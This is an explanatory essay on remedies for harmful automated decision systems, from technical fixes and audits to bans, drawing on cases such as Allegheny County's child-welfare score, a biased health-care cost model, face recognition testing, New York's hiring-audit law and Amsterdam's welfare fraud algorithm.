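# Banning or Fixing Automated Decision Systems, and the Case for Resisting Automation Altogether

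## What does it mean to fix or to forbid an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces scores or recommendations that officials or firms use to make them. Courts use these systems to help decide whom to jail until trial, employers to screen applicants, lenders to set interest rates, and welfare agencies to look for fraud. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of serious harm in the Netherlands, where the authorities relied on a fraud-detection algorithm they introduced in 2013 and wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Many of the accusations were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to contest them. The prime minister and his entire cabinet resigned as a result.

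People who agree that this was a disaster can still disagree about the remedy. Some would repair the software or set better rules for its use. Others would forbid it, and a smaller group opposes any use of software to judge people.

Wang and colleagues use college admissions to illustrate three kinds of decision software. A college could automate a rule its staff have already written, such as admitting anyone who has a test score above some line and at least one extracurricular activity. It could instead fit a statistical model to its admissions officers' past decisions, so that the software copies their judgement, including their prejudices. Or it could predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit the people with the best predictions. Most of the dispute is about prediction, and Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe many automated decision systems as built to solve prediction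 problems. Officials usually receive the prediction as a risk score, a number for how likely a person is to do or need something, computed from the records of other people.

### The steps of a scoring tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one such score, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. County staff take calls from people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. State law requires an immediate investigation of some allegations. For the rest, the county may investigate ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out"), and the tool helps only with that choice.

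It is based on past records. According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, with 800 pieces of information that the county already held when each call came in. According to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the data came from 21 sources, including child protection files, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The treatment records do not cover treatment that families pay for privately.

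Next the developers needed a target, the recorded event that the model would predict. Nobody has a complete record of which children came to harm, so they chose an event that the county does record, a judge ordering the child's removal from home within two years. The county reasoned that this outcome is reasonably independent of the agency that uses the tool, because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. Removal is still a substitute for harm, since a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a child may suffer for years without any judge hearing of it. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for the general public, nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

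The first version of the model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict the target from the records. It multiplies each of more than 100 factors *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results to a constant *b*₀ to get *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and converts *s* into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make these probabilities best match what happened in the old cases. For a new call, the software applies the same weights to the family's records and reports a score from 1 to 20. If several children lived in the household, the first version displayed the highest of their scores.

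The next step is to set a threshold, the score that triggers an action. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk" notice instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the notice is "low-risk" and the default is to dismiss. County leaders chose these cut-offs, and no calculation produces the number 18. The leaders have changed the policies over the years.

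An official makes the final decision and may disagree with the system. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed only 61 percent of the automatic recommendations to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018. The county's 2024 summary describes a fault that caused the software to display some wrong scores during the tool's first year. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens. Other screeners, though, told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high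 and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. So an error in the score does not always lead to a wrong decision about a family, and improving the score may not change the decision.

### Errors and the base rate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports, and in 50 of them a child is in serious danger. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the trait the tool looks for, is then 5 percent.

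| | Child in serious danger | Child not in serious danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the family | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| Tool does not flag the family | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a family that the tool wrongly flags, and a false negative is a family in danger that it misses. This imaginary tool looks good by some measures, since it catches 40 of the 50 children in danger and wrongly flags just 10 percent of the safe families. Yet 95 of the 135 families it flags, about 70 percent, are safe. The 10 percent figure is those 95 families as a share of all safe families, while the 70 percent figure is the same 95 as a share of all flagged families. Much of the confusion in this field comes from quoting one percentage as if it were the other.

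The low base rate causes the gap. If 200 of the 1,000 children were in danger and the tool had the same error rates for each kind of family, it would flag 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the tool in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 families correctly, while a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

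Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower cut-off might catch 45 of the 50 children instead of 40, but wrongly flag 190 families instead of 95. A statistician cannot determine from the data whether catching five more children is worth 95 more needless investigations.

Allegheny's real figures follow the same pattern. According to the county's 2019 FAQ, among children whose cases were investigated, about half of those the model scored as highest risk went into foster care within two years, compared with 1 percent of those it scored as lowest risk. About half of the highest-risk group therefore did not have the outcome that the tool predicts. Some of these cases may not be errors in the ordinary sense, since an investigation can bring help that makes removal unnecessary.

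Error rates can also differ between groups. The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A false positive here is a defendant whom the tool marks as high risk but who does not reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the rate for white defendants, as Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Much of the later research on fair algorithms began as an argument over that disparity.

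### The possible responses

A government or firm can respond to a harmful tool in several ways, ranging roughly from light restrictions to a complete ban.

| Response | What changes | What it could mean for a child-welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fix | The data, target, model or threshold | Developers take jail bookings out of the inputs |
| Procedural fix | The rules around the tool | Families can see the score and appeal |
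| Licence | The default: no use without permission | A regulator approves the score for one county and one purpose |
| Moratorium | Use stops until a set date or condition | The county switches the score off until outsiders have evaluated it |
| Ban on a use | One decision becomes off limits | Nobody may bring the score into a custody hearing |
| Ban on a kind of tool | A whole class of software becomes unlawful | No agency may score families for risk of maltreatment |
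| Wholesale resistance | Opposition extends to automated judgement of people as such | Opponents fight this score along with those for hiring, credit and bail |

The order is only rough, since a five-year moratorium on all facial recognition would restrict more than a permanent ban on some rare use of it. The effect of a moratorium depends almost entirely on the condition for ending it. A moratorium "until the error rates are equal" amounts to a demand for a technical fix, with the tool switched off in the meantime, while a moratorium with a condition that no developer can meet amounts to a ban.

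British police made a technical fix when they changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan, who gives that example, also distinguishes two kinds of procedural fix. Audits, impact assessments and consultations mostly take place while developers are designing a tool. Explanations and appeals come later and protect individuals against particular decisions, which is the kind of protection the Dutch parents lacked.

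Two other responses, abandonment and refusal, do not fit on the scale because they need no law. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a tool. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program after finding gender bias in it, and Wang and colleagues report that Oregon recalled its child-welfare tool after public criticism of Allegheny's. Refusal is a decision by the people affected, or by workers or researchers, not to take part.

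Most of these responses can be combined, and Allegheny has combined three. The first version of its tool also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. As a technical fix, the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. As procedural fixes, it commissioned an independent ethical analysis and two outside evaluations. It also keeps the score from investigators and caseworkers so that it cannot influence a decision to take a child away. This works like a ban on one use, though it rests on the county's own policy rather than a statute. A legislature could go further and require a licence for the screening use as well. Responses at the far end of the scale are harder to combine with the others. A person who opposes automated judgement as such can hardly endorse a licence for it, but might well accept a moratorium as a start.

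### Where the dispute came from

The language of "fixes" predates these tools. According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, the term "technological fix" was coined in 1965 by Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Weinberg thought social problems were hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how often engineers could get round the problem without that persuasion. One of his favourite examples was the intra-uterine device, which requires a single decision, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. Another was the safer car, which prevents injuries even if people continue to drive drunk.

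Weinberg was more open about the drawbacks than the term's later reputation suggests. In the same article, Weinberg concedes that such fixes tend to be incomplete and "to replace one social problem with another", and that technology "will never replace social engineering". But Weinberg thought technology could widen the options and "buy time".

A risk score is itself a fix of this kind. Allegheny County gave its screeners one because their decisions had been inconsistent. They had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Adjusting the score afterwards is a fix to an earlier fix. Narayanan calls the pursuit of fair algorithms "a bandage for a bandage" in fields such as hiring, where the underlying process needs repair, but grants that it is hard to test whether small improvements hold back larger reforms.

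Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early case for forbidding automated decisions. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how deeply people became involved with it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. But in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, he argued that they "ought not be given such tasks". They might reach correct decisions in some cases, he wrote, but on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". Making a model more accurate does not answer this objection, since it does not depend on the error rate.

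In a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy wrote that he could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, confirmed that tasks computers should not do were "genuinely a main point of the book", and answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient. Both agreed that computers should not do tasks that nobody should do, but they disagreed about whether some tasks should be done only by people. Weizenbaum objected partly because he believed that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, though he offered no evidence from patients.

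Weizenbaum's second worry bears more directly on welfare offices and courts. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody with a basis for challenging it. A procedural fix that requires an official to give reasons and hear appeals could at least partly address this.

The two camps are often called the first and second waves of algorithmic accountability, names that come from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, Pasquale described a first wave of critics who try to improve existing systems and a second wave who ask whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) summarized the change as a move from "What should algorithms do?"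 to "Should we use an algorithm?" Pasquale drew on a question from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum about which systems deserve to be built. Pasquale had also partly belonged to the first wave, admitting in Real Life's *Odd Numbers* to having been "too focused on narrowly legalistic questions" while playing down larger issues of political economy.

Pasquale illustrates the difference with mental health apps and lending. First-wave critics of a mental health app check whether the developers' language data covers people with different accents and ways of speaking, while second-wave critics ask whether cheap software is pushing out better, more expensive human professionals. In lending, first-wave critics look for bias in credit scores, while second-wave critics ask whether the loans are predatory to begin with, as with the Kenyan phone apps that sometimes charge 100 percent a year.

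In 2019 Pasquale thought the two waves "largely complementary". First-wave researchers had found and corrected clear faults and made the public aware of them. Second-wave critics had slowed the spread of the technology, which gave the first wave time to work out reforms. But Pasquale expected some clashes, and thought facial recognition a likely source of one. Facial recognition systems make more mistakes with the faces of minorities, and the obvious technical fix is to add more of those faces to the databases. A critic who considers facial recognition oppressive would see this fix as "predatory inclusion", because it would make the systems better at identifying the people the critic wants to protect from them.

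## What can a technical fix repair?

Adding minority faces to a database repairs the data a system learns from. Other repairs act on other parts of the system or on the people around it, so any one repair can work as intended and still leave the harm in place.

| Repair | What it changes | A fault it can remove | A fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better-balanced data | The records used in training | High error rates for a group with few examples | Records that are wrong in a consistent direction |
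| A better target | The event the model predicts | A poor stand-in for what people need or do | The lack of any usable record of the real thing |
| Reweighting or constraints | The training procedure | Unequal rates between groups the developer has listed | Unequal rates between groups nobody listed |
| A new threshold | The score that triggers action | Too many false positives, or too many misses | A score that ranks people in the wrong order |
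| Human review | Who makes the final decision | Mistakes a reviewer can recognise | Mistakes that look plausible |
| Outside audit | What the owner and the public know | Ignorance of a disparity | The disparity, unless somebody acts on it |

### Data, training and thresholds

More data helps most when the existing data contains few records of a group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the extreme example of a system trained on pictures of only one Black person, which would probably associate dark skin with that person and fail to tell other Black people apart. More pictures would fix this. But extra records are little use if they all err in the same direction. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, discuss models that predict crime from arrests. Where police patrol one group more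 heavily, they make more arrests for the same amount of crime, and further arrest records only show more precisely whom the police arrest.

Deleting a sensitive column such as race often leaves the same information in other columns. A home address, for example, can reveal a person's race with fair accuracy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore calls deleting the column a naive approach.

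Reweighting keeps all the records but makes some count more than others. Suppose an employer hired 50 of 100 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants, an overall hiring rate of 37.5 percent. The developer can count each hired woman as 1.5 people and each hired man as 0.75, then adjust the weights of the rejected applicants so that each group still totals 100. Both groups now have a hiring rate of 37.5 percent, so the weighted data contain no overall link between sex and hiring for the model to learn.

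A constraint targets the same disparity during training. Ordinary training minimises only prediction error, but with a constraint the developer minimises error + *λ* × gap. The gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates or error rates, and *λ* sets how much accuracy to give up to close it.

Both methods affect only the groups and the rates that the developer has chosen. Buyl and De Bie construct an example in which men and women receive favourable decisions equally often, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, yet darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men receive them less often than everyone else. A developer could list every combination, but two sexes, five ethnic groups and five age bands make 50 groups. Ferrara found that standard measures often indicate bias in such small groups when the difference is only noise.

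A model can also satisfy a fairness constraint in ways that defeat its purpose. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts says "there are a billion ways to achieve" equal selection of men and women. One is to choose the best men and a random set of women. Developers must also decide which rate to equalise, and the possible measures conflict, as Amsterdam's officials discovered.

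Changing the threshold is easy because nobody has to retrain the model. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default confidence threshold of 80 percent, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 percent for police work. A higher threshold prevents many false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. It also can't correct a score that ranks people in the wrong order, as a widely used medical tool did.

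### A better target for a health-care score

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest such commercial tools, using the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

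At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

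The developers had already excluded race from the inputs. The bias came from the model's target, which was each patient's future cost. The model predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated how ill Black patients were.

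The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
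| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7 percent. That is still well below the 46.5 percent from the simulation, although the two figures come from different exercises. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the change counts as a loss depends on what the hospital wants the programme to do.

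When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The test used existing records, and the company had not yet added the change to its product when the study was published. Still, the test shows that a serious bias can have a single cause that developers know how to remove.

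### Face recognition since Gender Shades

An outside audit prompted the other well-known repair. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 percent, against 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity, and not just general progress in the field, caused much of the improvement.

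Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses someone's sex, is used to check whether two photographs show the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests hundreds of these systems and has found large gains in accuracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the leading system for comparing mugshots in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Error rates have roughly halved every two years over several decades.

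Large differences between groups remain, mainly in false matches. In NIST's tests of the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) reported that, among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana.

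These ratios are uncertain because photographs may be mislabeled more often in some countries than in others, and the cameras may differ too. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that racial differences in practice were closer to a factor of 1.5, though a vendor has an interest in reporting a low figure.

Whether the gap has shrunk depends on how one measures it. If two groups' error rates fall from 4 and 2 percent to 2 and 1 percent, the difference halves but the ratio stays at two. In face recognition, the absolute differences have clearly fallen. The ratios have varied by company, with some companies' successive versions becoming much less biased and others' becoming more biased. This variation is encouraging for repair because it suggests that design choices matter. NIST also reported in December 2019 that the most equitable algorithms for searching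 a database were among the most accurate, so developers do not always have to choose between equity and accuracy.

The right repair depends on the type of error. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces many missed matches to bad photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall. Better lighting and cameras can fix those errors. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data includes too few faces from a group.

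Accuracy on good photographs is also a poor guide to accuracy in the worst uses. The best system for mugshots missed one true match in 500, but it missed one in 30 when it matched pictures from a kiosk to visa photographs. Surveillance images are often much worse. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people. More balanced training data might have prevented some of these matches, but only a rule requiring other evidence would stop police from arresting someone on a match alone.

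### Can people catch the errors?

Many laws deal with the remaining errors by requiring a person to check the output. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the supervision these policies require. A reviewer has to recognise which outputs are wrong, but in experiments Green cites, people followed bad algorithmic advice and overrode good advice. Green also thinks the requirement can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who used it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

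The health-care study supports this argument. Doctors made the final choice about most patients, and 19.2 percent of the people who entered the programme were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent. The doctors corrected little or none of the bias, even though they had the patients' records.

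Face recognition software is often more accurate than the person checking it. Its mistakes tend to involve people who look alike, whom a human reviewer is also likely to confuse.

In Allegheny County, however, human oversight did help. Call screeners, who had the caller's allegations as well as the score, partly compensated for faulty scores. Green's argument is therefore strongest against a general rule that "a human must review the output". Oversight may work in a particular office, but an agency has to measure the results to find out. Judges who override bail scores provide another test of it.

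### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make outside audits routine. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began in July 2023. Mayuga (2025), the head of the agency responsible, told the city council that the law prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

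The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies with Local Law 144 by posting the summary on its website, although other discrimination laws still apply.

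Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audit reports. By November 2024 they had found 44, containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, though according to an industry report more than 98 percent of those companies used applicant-tracking software.

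Many of the missing companies may be within the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because when an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

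The audits that do exist are hard to interpret. In 53 percent of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and even a modest amount of missing data can greatly change the ratios. Suppose the example above had 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60 percent, and the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these bounds for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

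Some auditors did not use data from real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few records, and one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the right agency. The city has agreed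 to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

Gender Shades was also an outside audit, and it led companies to change their products within months. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the test, applied it to every company, and named the company responsible for each result. Local Law 144 has the employer arrange the audit, does not require audits to be comparable, and sets no penalty for a bad result.

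### When repair tends to succeed

Both successful repairs had a target that outsiders could measure. They could check whether two photographs showed the same person. Illness is harder to define, but Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the score with blood pressure readings, laboratory results and diagnoses. A model that predicts crime cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a record of the crimes that police never discovered. Without that record, a developer cannot establish the actual false positive rate for each group, let alone equalise it.

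People also need to agree on what the tool is for. Weerts points out that a fairness measure can show that a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for the difference. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about European Union law. Judges there decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disadvantage is too large, and the law deliberately gives no fixed number that a programmer could build in. The paper proposes a standard statistic as evidence but would leave the verdict to the judge. This problem hardly arose in the health-care case, since few people would defend giving a sicker patient less help because that patient had cost less in the past.

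Finally, someone with control of the tool has to change it. The health-care manufacturer checked the criticism against its own data and worked with its critics, but Obermeyer and colleagues warn that this response may not be typical. The researchers also had unusually complete access to a commercial product's inputs, outputs and target. Most outsiders see much less, and companies may not look for problems themselves. As one technology worker quoted by Buyl and De Bie put it, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

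A regulator can sometimes compensate for an owner's unwillingness to repair a system. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is sceptical of audits as a general remedy, contrasts them with narrower inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms, where inspectors were looking for a violation of a legal standard. Even a willing owner may decide that a repair costs too much. Weerts thinks a fraud-detection algorithm could be acceptable in some cases "if you really do it right", but doubts that it is always worth the expense of developing it, maintaining it and involving all the necessary experts, when the same money might prevent fraud in the first place.

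## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm?

Amsterdam's welfare department tried hard to build a fair algorithm. In 2019, as the national childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, it began designing Smart Check, a tool for picking out welfare applications that might contain serious errors or fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, another algorithm, in Rotterdam, ranked welfare recipients by their clothing and fluency in Dutch and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Amsterdam's officials believed they could use similar software without causing such harm.

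Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and the officials sent back the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

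### The model and its first critics

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to an investigator. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, cited in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

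Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first decision, whether to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the tool would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

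The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether city staff had judged a case "investigation-worthy". The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Allegheny's first model multiplied each factor by a fixed weight. An explainable boosting machine instead learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the results, so a caseworker can see how much an applicant's savings or address history contributed to the score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

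The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. After several meetings with the developers, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, but continued the project. The city's own summary, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), describes the council's input as valuable, although the council had asked the city to end the project rather than improve the model.

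### Four measures of the same model

To test for bias, officials first had to decide which kind of inequality mattered. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four common measures.

| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, by everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
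| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, by everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A critic could correctly say that non-Dutch applicants were 70 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, using the false positive rate, or about 30 percent more likely, using the false positive share. A defender could reply, also correctly, that a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was 16 percent less likely to be wrong, using the false discovery rate.

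Much of the disagreement is explained by the groups' different base rates, the share of applicants worth investigating. Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants were 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants and 25.86 percent of those not worth investigating. Those not worth investigating were therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53 percent, of Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 47 percent. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 17.68/43.88, or 40 percent, and a base rate of 60 percent.

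We need two more quantities, precision and recall, to see how the measures constrain each other. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or 100 percent minus the false discovery rate. Recall is the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88 percent of all Dutch applicants, so its recall for them was 20.88/47, or 44 percent. For non-Dutch applicants, recall was 59 percent.

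Now let *p* be a group's base rate. The wrongly flagged are (1 − *p*) × false positive rate, as a share of the group, and the correctly flagged are *p* × recall. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of wrong flags for each correct one, which is also (1 − precision)/precision. Rearranging gives

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall.

The false positive rate is about 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants, which matches the table. If the developers had given both groups the Dutch precision and recall, the rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 1.48 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 43 percent, still far above the Dutch 26 percent. No change to the model can alter the first factor, because it depends only on the base rate.

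The general theorem follows directly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published it in 2017 in work on scores like COMPAS. If two groups have different base rates, and a tool flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each group, its precision, recall and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups.

Lighthouse Reports describes the result more loosely as a guarantee that narrowing the gap in false positive rates will widen the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. The theorem rules out closing every gap, but a more accurate model can narrow them all at once. A hypothetical tool might catch 90 percent of the cases worth investigating in each group and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. With base rates of 47 and 60 percent, it would flag 45 percent of Dutch applicants and 56 percent of non-Dutch ones, and about 6 and 4 percent of those flags would be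 wrong. The gaps in flag rates, false discovery rates and false positive rates would all be smaller than the original model's. The measures conflicted so severely in Amsterdam partly because the model made so many mistakes.

The base rates reflect how city staff had labelled the cases, and staff may have judged some groups more harshly. So the 60 percent figure does not show that 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants had made serious errors.

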